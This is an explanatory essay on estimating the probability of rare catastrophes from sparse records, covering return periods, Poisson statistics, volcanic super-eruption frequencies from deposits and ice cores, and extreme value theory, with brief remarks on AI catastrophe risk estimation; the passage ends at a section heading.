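# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes from sparse records, from volcanoes to AI

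## Return periods, yearly probabilities and the records behind them

Probabilistic hazard assessment estimates how often to expect damaging events of a given size, such as floods, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Engineers use the results to decide how high to build a levee, insurers to price a policy, and governments to decide which dangers deserve money. For common events, the work is mostly counting past cases. The rarest and largest events have happened only a handful of times, or never, in the years covered by records, but planners still have to estimate how likely they are.

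For example, to enforce the US National Flood Insurance Act of 1968, officials brought together about 50 floodplain specialists to set a standard for which land the rules would cover. The group chose the "100-year flood", although few river gauges had a hundred years of readings. PBS Wisconsin's *The 100-year flood concept is showing its age* quotes one account of the meeting as saying that there were no data on such floods but the phrase had "a nice sound".

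Hydrologists estimate a 100-year flood from a shorter record by fitting a curve to the largest flow of each year and reading the 100-year level off it. The US Geological Survey asks for at least ten years of data, and its *Floods* adds that a hydrologist will usually have more confidence in an estimate based on thirty. The tail of the curve, which covers the largest and rarest events, matters most for catastrophes but is based on the fewest observations.

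### Two ways to state a frequency

The exceedance probability is the probability of at least one event of a given size or larger within a stated time, often a year. The return period is the average waiting time until such an event. When the yearly probability is small, the return period in years is very nearly one divided by that probability. USGS, for example, pairs a 1% yearly chance with a return period of 100 years, and 0.2% with 500 years.

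To get from one year to a longer span, hazard scientists usually treat the events as a Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently of one another at a steady rate. Call the rate λ, in events per year. Cut a span of t years into n thin slices, so that each slice has a chance of about λt/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices get thinner this approaches exp(−λt). The return period R is 1/λ, so the chance of at least one event within t years is

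P = 1 − exp(−t/R).

In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimated a return period of 17,000 years for super-eruptions, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material. For a century, t/R is 100/17,000, or about 0.0059, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.6%. When t/R is this small, the division alone gives almost the same answer.

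It matters when t is a large fraction of R. The chance of at least one 100-year flood is 26% over thirty years and 63% over a hundred, so more than a third of centuries would pass without one, and some others would have two or three. Designers often use the formula in reverse, to find the return period a structure must withstand. In an exercise from TU Delft's textbook chapter *Return Period & Design Life*, an object must last 25 years with no more than a 5% chance of failure, which means it must withstand the 487-year event.

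### Why "overdue" is a mistake

Under the Poisson model, if s years have passed without an event, the chance of waiting at least t more years is exp(−(s + t)/R) divided by exp(−s/R), which equals exp(−t/R). This chance doesn't depend on s, so an event can't be overdue.

Yellowstone has had three very large explosions, 2.08 million, 1.3 million and 631,000 years ago. Michael Poland, the geophysicist in charge of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, points out that the two gaps average about 725,000 years, not the 600,000 that people cite when they call the volcano overdue. Even if it erupted at regular intervals, the next explosion would be some 100,000 years away. But he regards an average of two numbers as basically meaningless, and USGS's *Is Yellowstone overdue for an eruption?*, updated in January 2026, makes the same point.

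The s cancels because of how the model is defined, and geologists have to determine whether a real hazard behaves that way. Poland contrasts volcanoes with faults. The rocks on either side of a fault move at a nearly constant rate for thousands of years or more, stress builds up, and the resulting earthquakes can be fairly regular, so the time since the last one helps in estimating when the next will come. Yellowstone's smaller eruptions depart from the Poisson model in the opposite direction. Its lava flows came in tight clusters, several within a few thousand years, with gaps of up to hundreds of thousands of years between clusters, because new magma arrives in batches. With that pattern, a long gap since the last flow suggests, if anything, that another is less likely to come soon.

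Return periods seem to encourage the mistaken belief that a flood becomes due after a long gap. *Expressing flood likelihood* (Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn, 2018) reports two experiments that described a flood hazard to participants as either a return period or a probability, varied how recently a flood had happened, and asked how likely and how worrying another one was. In both, the return period produced a "flood is due" effect, in which people think a flood is less likely just after one has struck and more likely after a long gap. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) also says that the public hears a schedule when engineers state a probability. USGS hydrologists preferred "100-year recurrence interval" for many years but are now moving to "1-percent annual exceedance probability", partly for this reason.

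Rougier and colleagues also prefer exceedance probabilities, partly because they share the worry about misreading and partly for a technical reason. A waiting time has no upper limit, so very long but improbable waits can dominate its average. Suppose a geologist thinks a volcano is equally likely to erupt once in 1,000 years or once in a million. Her average waiting time is 500,500 years, and her average yearly probability is about 1 in 2,000. Both figures describe the same state of knowledge, but anyone who saw only the first would think the volcano nearly harmless. If she cannot rule out rates arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait may even be infinite, while the probability still has a finite average. Rougier and colleagues therefore compute the exceedance probability first and quote its reciprocal where a reader wants a return period.

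### Which past, and does it still apply?

The formula uses the same R for the future as for the record, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. The assumption often fails for rivers. Dams and paving over fields both change the flow, although USGS notes that development affects common floods much more than rare ones, because in a very large flood the soil is already saturated and rain runs off it much as it runs off a road. A changing climate is harder to deal with. Rootzén and Katz (2013) argue in *Design Life Level* that return periods do not apply to a changing climate, and propose stating the risk over the whole life of a structure instead.

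When the rate changes over time, the formula still works with the sum of the yearly rates in place of t/R. If a flood's rate climbs steadily from 1% to 2% a year over five decades, the sum is 0.75 and the chance of at least one flood is 53%, compared with 39% if the rate stays at 1%. This calculation requires knowing how the rate will change, which the record of past floods does not show.

An estimate of how often something happens also depends on its reference class, the set of past cases used to make the estimate. Yellowstone has at least two. Its own three explosions suggest a volcano that repeats itself every several hundred thousand years. The other class is all the volcanic systems that have produced a super-eruption. According to USGS, most of those never produced a second, which suggests that Yellowstone may well not produce another. Statistics alone can't settle which class is right.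 The state of the magma chamber also matters, since only 5 to 15% of it is molten and there may not be enough liquid to feed a large eruption. For estimating the chance of a super-eruption *somewhere*, the natural class is every volcano on Earth, which is why the global return period can be as short as 17,000 years when Yellowstone's is 725,000.

### Chance and ignorance

A yearly probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting* (Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan, 2021) separates. Aleatory variability is chance in the process itself. Even someone who knew a volcano's long-run eruption rate exactly could not predict the year of the next eruption. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that rate. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory variability.

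A rate estimated from few events is very uncertain, but the uncertainty can be quantified. Rougier and colleagues' database holds four eruptions from the past 100,000 years with magnitudes between 7.5 and 8.5. Each whole step on the magnitude scale means ten times the erupted mass, and super-eruptions start at 8. The obvious estimate of the rate is four per 100,000 years, but a process that averaged two or seven over that period would also produce four quite often by chance.

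In the 1930s, the statistician F. Garwood worked out how to set limits on the average. The lower limit is the average at which four or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the average at which four or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives these limits for four events as 1.09 and 10.24. The data therefore fit anything from about 1.1 to 10.2 eruptions per 100,000 years. That is a return period of 9,800 to 92,000 years, or a 0.1% to 1% chance per century.

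That is close to a factor of ten, from arithmetic alone. The calculation assumes that there were only four eruptions of that size. Rougier and colleagues suspect that several more have yet to be identified, which helps to explain why their preferred return period for a super-eruption is shorter than a count of four would suggest.

Estimates become more precise as the number of recorded events grows, but slowly. Garwood's *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* also gives limits at the looser 90% level, where four recorded events yield a range of 1.37 to 9.15 for the expected number, and fifty yield a range of 39 to 63. The top of the range is nearly seven times the bottom with four events, and 1.6 times with fifty. At one event per 17,000 years, fifty events would take 850,000 years to accumulate.

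Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, recommends Garwood's confidence interval to physicists and stresses that the 95% describes the procedure. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true average at least 95% of the time, but this does not assign a 95% probability to any particular interval. That requires a credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability given the model and the data. Calculating one requires a prior, a statement of what one believed about the rate before looking at the data. The prior hardly matters with thousands of observations, but with four it can change the answer, and two competent people may start from different priors.

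Both kinds of interval also depend on the model being roughly right. It may be wrong because the volcano does something nobody had thought of, a possibility that Marzocchi and colleagues call ontological error and that no interval covers, however wide. The remedy is to compare forecasts with what happens, but this takes enough independent observations, and volcanoes that seldom erupt usually don't provide them. In 2021, Marzocchi and colleagues knew of no volcanic hazard model that had met the conditions for a formal test.

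### Where the numbers come from

When the written record runs out, researchers look elsewhere. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found techniques ranging from philosophical analysis and opinion polls to toy models and fault trees. The main kinds of evidence are these:

- natural archives, such as ash beds and ice cores, which preserve events from before written history
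- tail extrapolation, in which a statistician fits a curve to the events on record and extends it past the largest
- the absence of events, since a long enough quiet spell puts a ceiling on the rate
- expert judgement, at its most careful when the organisers also test the experts on questions with known answers
- step-by-step models, which split an accident into stages and give each stage a probability
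- surveys and forecasting tournaments, which ask people for the final number directly
- rates measured in AI systems, meaning how often a system misbehaves in tests or in use

The last item is included because governments and researchers now want the same kind of probability estimate for AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm caused by AI, that they have for eruptions. Sources differ on how large the harm must be, so their estimates are hard to compare unless each threshold is stated. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of eruptions, AI and four other threats. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out at the research organisation RAND, and the summary table in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* lists the hazards side by side.

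The table lists a yearly exceedance probability of 6.7 in 100,000 for a super-eruption, or a return period of about 15,000 years. Asteroids about 300 metres across, big enough to devastate a country, hit Earth roughly every 100,000 years. These figures come from deposits, craters and telescope surveys, and human decisions don't change how often a volcano builds up enough magma to erupt. The probability of nuclear war is harder to estimate. Physicists understand the direct effects of the weapons well, but estimates of the chance of a war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and leaders can change the risk quickly.

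The row for AI has no probability or return period. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and say it depends on many factors, including human decisions about the safety and use of AI systems. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling with which to assess it.

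## Reading eruption frequency from deposits and ice

No written account of a super-eruption exists, so the 17,000-year return period that Rougier and colleagues estimated had to come from the ground. A large explosive eruption drops ash over a wide area and buries the country around the volcano under flows of hot ash and gas. Geologists measure how thick these deposits are in many places, work out the total volume and convert it to a mass. The magnitude is then

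M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kg) − 7,

so the 10¹⁵ kg of a super-eruption comes out as M8.

A public database called LaMEVE (Large Magnitude Explosive Volcanic Eruptions) collects these measurements, and Rougier and colleagues took from it 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. Most of the older eruptions are missing from the database, and the recorded sizes cluster on round numbers, so dividing the number of eruptions of each size by 100,000 would not give a reliable rate.

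### Rounded sizes and lost eruptions

Recorded magnitudes cluster at exactly 4, 5, 6 and 7, which must come from the people measuring them. Rougier and colleagues traced part of the clustering to 163 eruptions for which the original source gave only a value on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), an older scale with whole-number steps. The LaMEVE database listed a VEI 6 eruption as M6.0, although it could have been anything up to 6.9. Using the lowest possible value makes eruptions look smaller than they were, and large ones rarer. The clusters remained even without those 163 eruptions, probably because volcanologists round values close to a whole number to avoid a false impression of accuracy, though Rougier and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation.

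Rounding magnitudes can make large eruptions look too frequent, depending on how analysts group them. If the groups run from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7, an eruption of M5.8 rounded to 6.0 moves up a group, while one of M6.2 rounded to 6.0 stays where it was. Each group therefore gains eruptions that belong in the one below. Rougier and colleagues used groups centred on whole numbers, such as 5.5 to 6.5, so that rounding to the nearest whole number moves no eruption across a boundary. They got a return period of 1,200 years for M7. Sheldrake and Caricchi, who analysed the same database in 2017 with boundaries at the whole numbers, got 420 years. Rougier and colleagues suspect that rounding explains part of the gap.

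The missing eruptions are a bigger problem. *Characterisation of the Quaternary eruption record* (Brown, Crosweller and colleagues, 2014) examined an earlier version of LaMEVE with 1,883 eruptions from the past 2.6 million years. Half of them occurred in the last 20,000 years, less than 1% of the time covered. About 40% were in Japan, partly because Japanese geologists have studied their ash beds thoroughly. The database holds 56 eruptions between M4 and M5 per century since 1900, but only about 8 per century between 450 and 1500 CE.

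Brown and colleagues reject the possibility that volcanoes have become more active, for two reasons. The plate and mantle movements that control volcanism change over millions of years, far too slowly to explain the rise in recorded eruptions. And a real increase should affect eruptions of all sizes about equally, whereas the shortfall in the older record is much worse for small eruptions. Half of the recorded M4 to M5 eruptions are younger than about 5,000 years. For M8 and above, the halfway point is 935,000 years, much closer to the 1.3 million that a complete record would give. Erosion and burial easily explain this pattern, since thin deposits disappear first.

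To deal with under-recording, Rougier and colleagues plotted the running total of eruptions in each size group against time. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists find all of them, the total climbs in a straight line. Going back from the present, the first clear bend or gap marks the point before which the record is incomplete. They picked this point by eye for each group below M7.5 and discarded everything older. Most of the eruptions left in those groups are from the last 2,000 years. Discarding so much data widens the error bars, but they preferred that to a precise estimate that was too low.

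The rate for each size group is then the number of eruptions left in it divided by the number of years kept. Rougier and colleagues treated the eruptions as a Poisson process and used a refinement of Garwood's method to put a confidence interval on each rate.

### Eight eruptions that nobody has found

This approach does not work for the largest eruptions. The last 2,000 years contain none above M7.5, so Rougier and colleagues had to use the whole 100,000-year record for that group and accept that some eruptions would be missing.

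When they plotted the rates on a logarithmic scale, the groups below M7.5 fell close to a straight line, but the group from M7.5 to M8.5 fell well below it. That group has four recorded eruptions and would need about twelve to match the trend. They concluded that about eight more remain to be identified, or somewhat fewer if geologists have underestimated the size of some M7 eruptions. Four eruptions give a rate of one per 25,000 years, and twelve would give one per 8,300.

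So the estimate changes by a factor of three depending on whether the line should be straight, and the dip has other possible explanations. Geologists may have underestimated the size of some very large eruptions. A reassessment of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini added the material inside the crater and raised its magnitude from M7.1 to M7.3. But only one eruption in the group below M7.5 is close to that boundary (Changbaishan, on the border of China and North Korea, at M7.4), so underestimates can't explain the whole shortfall. The last 10,000 years might also have been more active than the 90,000 before, which would inflate the rates of the smaller groups. Or the line might really bend near M7.5, though Rougier and colleagues could think of no physical reason for it to do so.

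They also argue, less convincingly, that long gaps in the record of the largest eruptions are a sign of missing ones. *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth* (Papale, 2018) showed that random timing alone produces similar clusters and long gaps, and warned against reading a gap as under-recording. With only a handful of events, gaps are to be expected whether or not eruptions are missing from the record.

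*Global database of large magnitude explosive eruptions for magnitude-frequency analysis* instead models the probability that an eruption is on record at all. For eruptions before the year 1, it estimates a probability of 40% at M8 and only 20% at M6. At 40%, four recorded eruptions would suggest ten in total, which is close to twelve. However, the model used data from the last 10,000 years, which contain no M8 eruption.

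### From the counts to 17,000 years

To get a return period for any magnitude, Rougier and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to all the groups together. This gives a smooth curve with two parameters, which can be straight or bent on their plot. They cut it off at M9.3, about the size of the largest explosive eruption known from any period. Moving the cut-off made no visible difference below M8.5.

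To account for uncertainty in the record, they assumed that zero, one or two eruptions in the M7 group belong in the next group up, with each number equally likely, and treated the resulting total for M7.5 to M8.5 as a minimum. A minimum can raise the estimated rate but not lower it, because any shortfall might be due to missing eruptions. The trend among smaller eruptions is mainly what limits the estimate, so the return period for super-eruptions depends heavily on data from smaller ones.

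The estimated return period for M8 eruptions is 17,000 years, with a 95% credible interval of 5,200 to 48,000, or a 0.2% to 1.9% chance per century. For M7 the return period is 1,200 years, with an interval of 680 to 2,100, which gives about an 8% chance per century of an eruption at least that large. These intervals account for the small number of eruptions and some of the uncertainty about the record, but not for the possibility that a smooth curve is the wrong shape.

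A 2015 assessment of extreme geological hazards calculated that a worldwide volcano monitoring system would be worth at least ten times its cost. That calculation used an older and much longer return period for super-eruptions, and Rougier and colleagues note that their shorter estimate strengthens the case for monitoring.

### Why the older estimate was so much longer

The older figure came from *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004), which listed every known eruption of M8 or more and found 42 in the past 36 million years. The paper gave a minimum rate of about 1.4 per million years, or one every 714,000 years, and an upper rate of 22 per million years, or one every 45,000 years. These rates imply a 0.014% to 0.22% chance of a super-eruption per century, and the upper end only just reaches the bottom of Rougier and colleagues'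 interval.

Much of the difference comes from the length of the record. Over 36 million years, erosion removes deposits, younger rocks cover them, and mountain building folds them into places where they are hard to recognise. Mason and colleagues called their lower figure a minimum for this reason, and nobody has a good estimate of how many eruptions are missing. The eruptions they counted also came in two pulses, so the average rate over 36 million years may differ from today's. They used only eruptions of M8 and above, so the much better record of smaller ones did not affect their estimate.

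The recent past is hard to reconcile with the minimum rate. At 1.4 super-eruptions per million years, the expected number in 100,000 years is 0.14, and the chance of two or more is just under 1%. Yet geologists know of at least two in the past 100,000 years. Toba in Indonesia erupted about 74,000 years ago with a magnitude of about 9, and Taupo in New Zealand produced the M8.1 Oruanui eruption about 25,500 years ago. At Rougier and colleagues' rate, the expected number is about six. Geologists would then have missed some, but it would not be surprising that they know of only two or three.

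### Do the largest eruptions follow the same rule?

The smooth curve is reasonable if large explosive eruptions are scaled-up versions of smaller ones. Rougier and colleagues also defend it on statistical grounds, because the worldwide curve combines hundreds of volcanoes and a kink in the behaviour of one type of volcano will mostly disappear in the mixture. But in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010) suspected that different mechanisms operate above M7, after a model that worked well up to that size failed beyond M8.

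Papale combined LaMEVE with the Smithsonian Institution's catalogue of eruptions from the last 12,000 years. For each VEI class, he kept only the recent period in which the cumulative number of eruptions rises at a roughly constant rate, which left 2,550 eruptions. Within every class, the waiting times between eruptions fitted the Poisson model, which supports using that model for the world as a whole. Sizes from VEI 3 upwards fitted a single power law, in which multiplying the volume by ten always divides the frequency by the same number, about nine with Papale's exponent of 1.95.

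With an exponent below 2, the average eruption size never stabilizes, however many eruptions are included, because occasionally a new one is large enough to shift it. Papale also takes the single power law as a sign that the same processes drive small and colossal eruptions. If that's right, volcanologists watching a restless volcano may never be able to use its warning signs to rule out a very large eruption.

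His rates drop more steeply for the largest eruptions, though. From VEI 3 to VEI 6, each step up makes eruptions five to eight times rarer. From VEI 6 to VEI 7 the factor is almost 40, and from VEI 7 to VEI 8 it is almost 30. That gives one VEI 7 eruption every 2,800 years and one VEI 8 every 78,000. Papale deliberately left the rates uncorrected for under-recording, and his test of the power law can't detect a problem in the top two classes, because it compares each class's share of all eruptions and VEI 7 and 8 together make up fewer than one in 10,000. The steeper drop begins where the record has to reach much further back, since the VEI 6 rate is based on roughly the last 2,400 years and the VEI 7 rate on more than 100,000. Eruptions missing from the record could explain the drop, and so could a real change in how the largest eruptions work.

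A similar question arises at individual volcanoes, where there is even less evidence. In *Is the volume-frequency distribution of eruptions a power-law?*, Ferrara, Selva and colleagues (2026) studied Taupo and Campi Flegrei, the volcanic field on the edge of Naples. The measured eruption sizes at both volcanoes look quite different from the power law that forecasters often assume for the size of the next eruption.

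Ferrara and colleagues asked whether measurement error could be the reason. If sizes follow a power law above some minimum, the smallest eruptions are the most common, so the highest bar in a chart of sizes is at the left edge. Errors in the volumes shift some of those small eruptions to either side, which turns the edge into a hump. The errors are large enough for this to matter, typically about 70% for well-studied eruptions and up to a factor of five for poorly studied ones.

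For Campi Flegrei, Ferrara and colleagues first tested the 27 most recent eruptions, from about 5,400 years ago to 1538. One of two statistical tests rejected the power law when they took the volumes at face value, but neither did when they assumed a 50% error in each volume. Both tests rejected it for the catalogue of all 63 eruptions with known volumes since about 14,300 years ago, even with the allowance for error. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the older part of the catalogue is badly incomplete. At Taupo, the tests did not reject the power law with 50% error, either for the last 12,000 years or for the full record since Oruanui.

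This is fairly weak support for a power law, because the fit improves as one assumes more error. For the 27 Campi Flegrei eruptions, increasing the assumed error from 25% to 75% raised the probability of a mismatch at least as bad as the observed one from 3% to 22% in the stricter test. Ferrara and colleagues have shown that the data are compatible with a power law, but so few eruptions would be compatible with other curves too.

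### Counting acid layers in the ice

Ice sheets preserve a record of eruptions even when no one has found the deposits. Large eruptions inject sulfur gases into the stratosphere, where they turn into droplets of sulfuric acid. Some of this acid falls on Greenland and Antarctica over the next few years, and later snow buries it. *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism* (Lin, Svensson and colleagues, 2022) used three cores from each ice sheet to count eruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago.

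Researchers first had to separate volcanic sulfate from the background that sea life and dust produce. For each core, they calculated a running median over windows of 50 to 180 years and counted a spike as volcanic if it rose far enough above the median relative to the usual scatter. Next they corrected for thinning, because the weight of the ice has squeezed 60,000-year-old layers in the Greenland cores to as little as a tenth of their original thickness. They then dropped the smaller deposits, which left 1,113 eruptions in Greenland and 737 in Antarctica. An eruption that shows up in both places must have spread sulfur around the world. To match deposits between the two, researchers counted the yearly layers between spikes and looked for the same pattern of intervals at both poles.

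This gave 85 worldwide eruptions, of which Lin and colleagues estimate that 69 emitted more sulfur than Tambora, the Indonesian eruption of 1815. Nobody could match the cores reliably between 24,500 and 16,500 years ago, so the count effectively covers 43,000 years. The 69 eruptions average about one every 620 years. Tambora was a VEI 7 eruption, and Rougier and colleagues' return period for M7 is 1,200 years, nearly twice as long. Given the chance variation in a count of 69, the return period could be anywhere from about 490 to 800 years, which overlaps slightly with Rougier and colleagues' uncertainty range.

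The agreement is better for the very largest eruptions. Lin and colleagues found three with at least the climate effect of Oruanui, including Oruanui itself, or an average of one every 14,000 years. They excluded a fourth, from Iceland, because its nearness to Greenland probably made it look larger than it was. With only three events, the range from chance alone is about one every 5,000 to 70,000 years. But this estimate comes from a different archive and requires no assumption about missing deposits.

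| Source | Evidence | About M7 | About M8 | Chance of M8 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Deposits, 36 million years, uncorrected | – | 45,000–714,000 years | 0.014–0.22% |
| Papale | Deposits and written records, uncorrected | 2,800 years | 78,000 years | 0.13% |
| Rougier and colleagues | Deposits and written records, corrected | 1,200 years | 17,000 years | 0.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Sulfur in ice, compared with Tambora and Oruanui | 620 years | 14,000 years | 0.7% |

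Lin and colleagues found that their rates were five to seven times higher than uncorrected geological rates. Correcting the geological rates removes most of that difference.

### Why sulfur and mass can disagree

Ice cores record the sulfur from an eruption rather than the amount of rock it ejected, which is what M measures. Lin and colleagues assume that bigger eruptions generally emit more sulfur, but Brown and colleagues warn that size and sulfur have no simple relationship. Oruanui belongs to a size class ten times larger than Tambora's, yet it emitted only about four times as much sulfur, according to estimates from ice. The 1783 Laki eruption in Iceland left more sulfate in Greenland than any other eruption in the last 2,500 years, although it mostly produced lava and would hardly count as a large explosive eruption.

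Laki was also close to Greenland. Sulfur from Iceland can reach Greenland through the lower atmosphere without entering the stratosphere, so a nearby eruption looks larger than it was. To correct for this, Lin and colleagues had to guess where each unidentified eruption took place. They trained a program on the ratio of sulfate at the two poles for 21 eruptions with known locations, and it placed 50 of the 85 eruptions north of 40°N.

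The loose link between sulfur and mass adds noise, and it should also make the rate from the ice higher than the rate from the deposits, even if both records were perfect. Eruptions slightly below M7 are far more common than those above it, so the sulfur-rich eruptions below M7 that pass the Tambora mark will outnumber the sulfur-poor M7 eruptions that fall short.

The ice record has gaps too. Researchers have matched 50 eruptions between Greenland and Antarctic ice from the last 2,500 years, about ten times the rate in older ice, so many older eruptions must have gone unmatched. One Greenland core shows no trace of the Oruanui eruption. The record can also contain false eruptions. Greenland ice seemed to record more eruptions in the coldest periods of the ice age, but most of the extra ones disappeared when Lin and colleagues smoothed the data over a few years. This suggests they were short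 seasonal bursts of dust or sea salt, since volcanic sulfate from the stratosphere takes several years to settle.

### Did melting ice change the rate?

We can use both archives to estimate future eruption rates only if the rate hasn't changed much. The end of the last ice age is an obvious test of this assumption. When thick ice melts, the pressure on the rock below falls, so the hot mantle melts more easily and the stresses that keep magma in place shift. Earlier work with catalogues of deposits suggested that eruptions worldwide became two to six times as frequent between 12,000 and 7,000 years ago.

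Lin and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Eruptions recorded in Greenland ice were 34% more frequent between 16,000 and 9,000 years ago than in the last 2,000 years, and the share of very large ones was noticeably higher. Antarctic ice showed no increase. This difference is consistent with the melting of the northern ice sheets causing the increase, since volcanoes near them, such as those in Iceland, would send most of their sulfur to Greenland.

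The rate is therefore not strictly constant, but an increase of a third in one hemisphere is small compared with the uncertainty for M8, where the top of the interval is nine times the bottom. Rougier and colleagues' choice of data also partly protects their estimates from this change. Most of their smaller eruptions come from the last 2,000 years, after the melting, and their eruptions above M7.5 were at low and middle latitudes, away from the ice sheets. They concede that the sea-level change of about 140 metres might have had some influence there, though nobody knows in which direction.

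The rest of the ice record supports them. From 60,000 to 21,000 years ago, eruptions in each size class were about as frequent as in the last 2,000 years. This suggests that geological databases show a steep rise towards the present because older deposits have been lost, as Brown and colleagues had argued. It is also evidence against the idea that eruptions above M7.5 look too rare because they are being compared with a recent burst of activity. A weaker version of that idea remains possible, because the very largest sulfur emissions seem to have been more common in parts of the ice age than they are now.

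### Los Chocoyos and its changing date

Closer study can change the estimated date of even a well-known super-eruption. Los Chocoyos, an eruption of the Atitlán volcano in what is now Guatemala, produced about 1,220 cubic kilometres of material. Geologists long dated it to about 84,000 years ago from its ash layer in sea-floor mud. A later study of zircon crystals in the deposit revised the date to 74,800 years ago, give or take 3,400 years. The new date was close to that of the Toba super-eruption, and some researchers proposed that the two eruptions, in quick succession, had helped bring on a long cold period.

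Innes, Hutchison and colleagues (2025), in *Ice core evidence for the Los Chocoyos supereruption disputes millennial-scale climate impact*, looked for traces of the Los Chocoyos eruption in ice from both poles. They found a very large sulfate spike dated to 79,500 years ago, give or take 3,400 years, and searched the ice around it for volcanic glass. Three tiny shards from Greenland and two from Antarctica had the same chemical make-up as the eruption's ash in Guatemala.

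The match rests on only five shards, which were too small for the trace-element tests that would have made it firmer, but other evidence supports it. The ash lies in a sea-floor core at a level dated to about 80,500 years ago, and no other large spike of the right age appears at both poles. Innes and colleagues also found that the earlier study had averaged its zircon ages in a way that favoured the younger ones. Weighting the same crystals differently gives 78,700 years. In the sea-floor record, about 5,000 years separate Los Chocoyos from Toba.

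The new date doesn't change the estimated return period, because Rougier and colleagues' method uses only the fact that an eruption happened within the last 100,000 years. It does matter for the assumption that eruptions are independent, which a pair of linked super-eruptions would have put in doubt.

Estimates of the eruption's effects also shrank. Chemical analysis of the rock had suggested that Los Chocoyos released about 523 million tonnes of sulfur. The ice cores indicate 226 million, though this may be too low because ash in a very large plume can drag sulfur down before it gets far. Temperature records in the same cores show that conditions returned to their pre-eruption state after a decade or two of cold, with no sign of cooling that lasted centuries. Such a cold spell could still be disastrous. But a return period for M8 eruptions only describes how often a certain mass of rock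 erupts, so estimating how often eruptions cause a given amount of harm requires separate evidence.

### What the method needs

The method works only if events leave traces that outlast the time between events, and if researchers can tell how many traces have disappeared. They can do this for volcanoes because monitoring now catches every large eruption, so the recent record shows what a complete one looks like. The cause of the events also has to stay roughly the same. Plate movements do, and where melting ice disturbed them, Lin and colleagues used a second archive to measure by how much.

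Estimating the frequency of the rarest events also requires many smaller events that follow the same statistical pattern. Without the eruptions between M4.5 and M7.5, Rougier and colleagues would have had only a handful of large ones, and their estimate would have had a very wide range. The assumption that M8 eruptions follow the same pattern as the smaller ones is still the weakest point in the estimate.

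Fieldwork can test whether the curve is smooth or has a kink. If the record of the past 100,000 years is missing about eight eruptions between M7.5 and M8.5, geologists should gradually find them, and Brown and colleagues describe the ash in sea-floor sediments as largely untapped. Each discovery would support the smooth curve, and finding none after a long search would be a reason to believe in the kink.

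## Extrapolating beyond the largest event on record

The designers of a dam or a nuclear power plant may need to know how hard the ground will shake once in 10,000 years. Seismometers have existed only since the 1880s, so the estimate must come mostly from smaller earthquakes. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the largest events on record to estimate how often larger ones happen. The curve that Rougier and colleagues fitted to eruptions comes from this theory.

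### How the theory works

Rivers and winds flow continuously, so analysts have to define what counts as a flood or a storm. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* describes two ways to do this. The block maxima method takes the largest value in each period, usually a year, as hydrologists do when estimating the 100-year flood. The threshold method takes every event above a chosen size, so a year with three such floods contributes all three.

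Suppose an event exceeds a high threshold by some amount. For a wide class of distributions, the probability that this amount is larger than y gets close to

P = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

as the threshold rises. This formula is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale β stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape ξ determines what happens far out in the tail:

- If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded. The probability reaches zero at y = β/|ξ|, and nothing larger can happen.
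- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), an exponential tail. Each extra metre of flood height, say, divides the frequency by the same factor.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Far enough out it follows a power law, with events ten times as large rarer by a factor of 10^(1/ξ). At ξ = 1 or more the average size is infinite, as in Papale's power law for eruptions.

Block maxima lead to the same shape. The largest flood of a year stays below some level x only if no flood that year exceeds x. Under the Poisson model, the chance of that is exp(−r), where r is the yearly rate of floods above x. Using the Pareto formula for r gives the generalized extreme value distribution,

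P(yearly maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where μ and σ set the location and scale, and ξ is the same as before.

### Two curves through the same floods

Suppose a river gauge has recorded 40 floods above 1,000 cubic metres per second in 40 years. One hydrologist fits an exponential tail with β = 200, and another fits a heavy tail with ξ = 0.25 and β = 160.

| Flow (m³/s) | Exponential tail (ξ = 0) | Heavy tail (ξ = 0.25) |
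|---|---|---|
| Floods above 1,100 in 40 years | 24 | 22 |
| Floods above 1,200 in 40 years | 15 | 13 |
| Floods above 1,400 in 40 years | 5 | 6 |
| Floods above 1,600 in 40 years | 2 | 3 |
| Size of the 100-year flood | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Size of the 10,000-year flood | 2,800 | 6,800 |

The expected counts differ by no more than two floods, so we can't tell from the record which hydrologist is right. With one flood a year above the threshold, the 10,000-year flood is the size that only one flood in 10,000 exceeds. Setting P to 1/10,000 and solving for y gives 200 × ln(10,000), or about 1,840, for the exponential tail. For the heavy tail it gives (160/0.25) × (10,000^0.25 − 1), or 5,760. Adding the threshold of 1,000 gives the sizes in the table.

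Data from more floods would improve the estimate, and lowering the threshold is an easy way to include them. But the formula is accurate only for the tail, and a lower threshold brings in ordinary floods that may follow a different curve. The theory also doesn't account for mechanisms that start to operate only beyond the largest event on record.

### A maximum size that real eruptions exceeded

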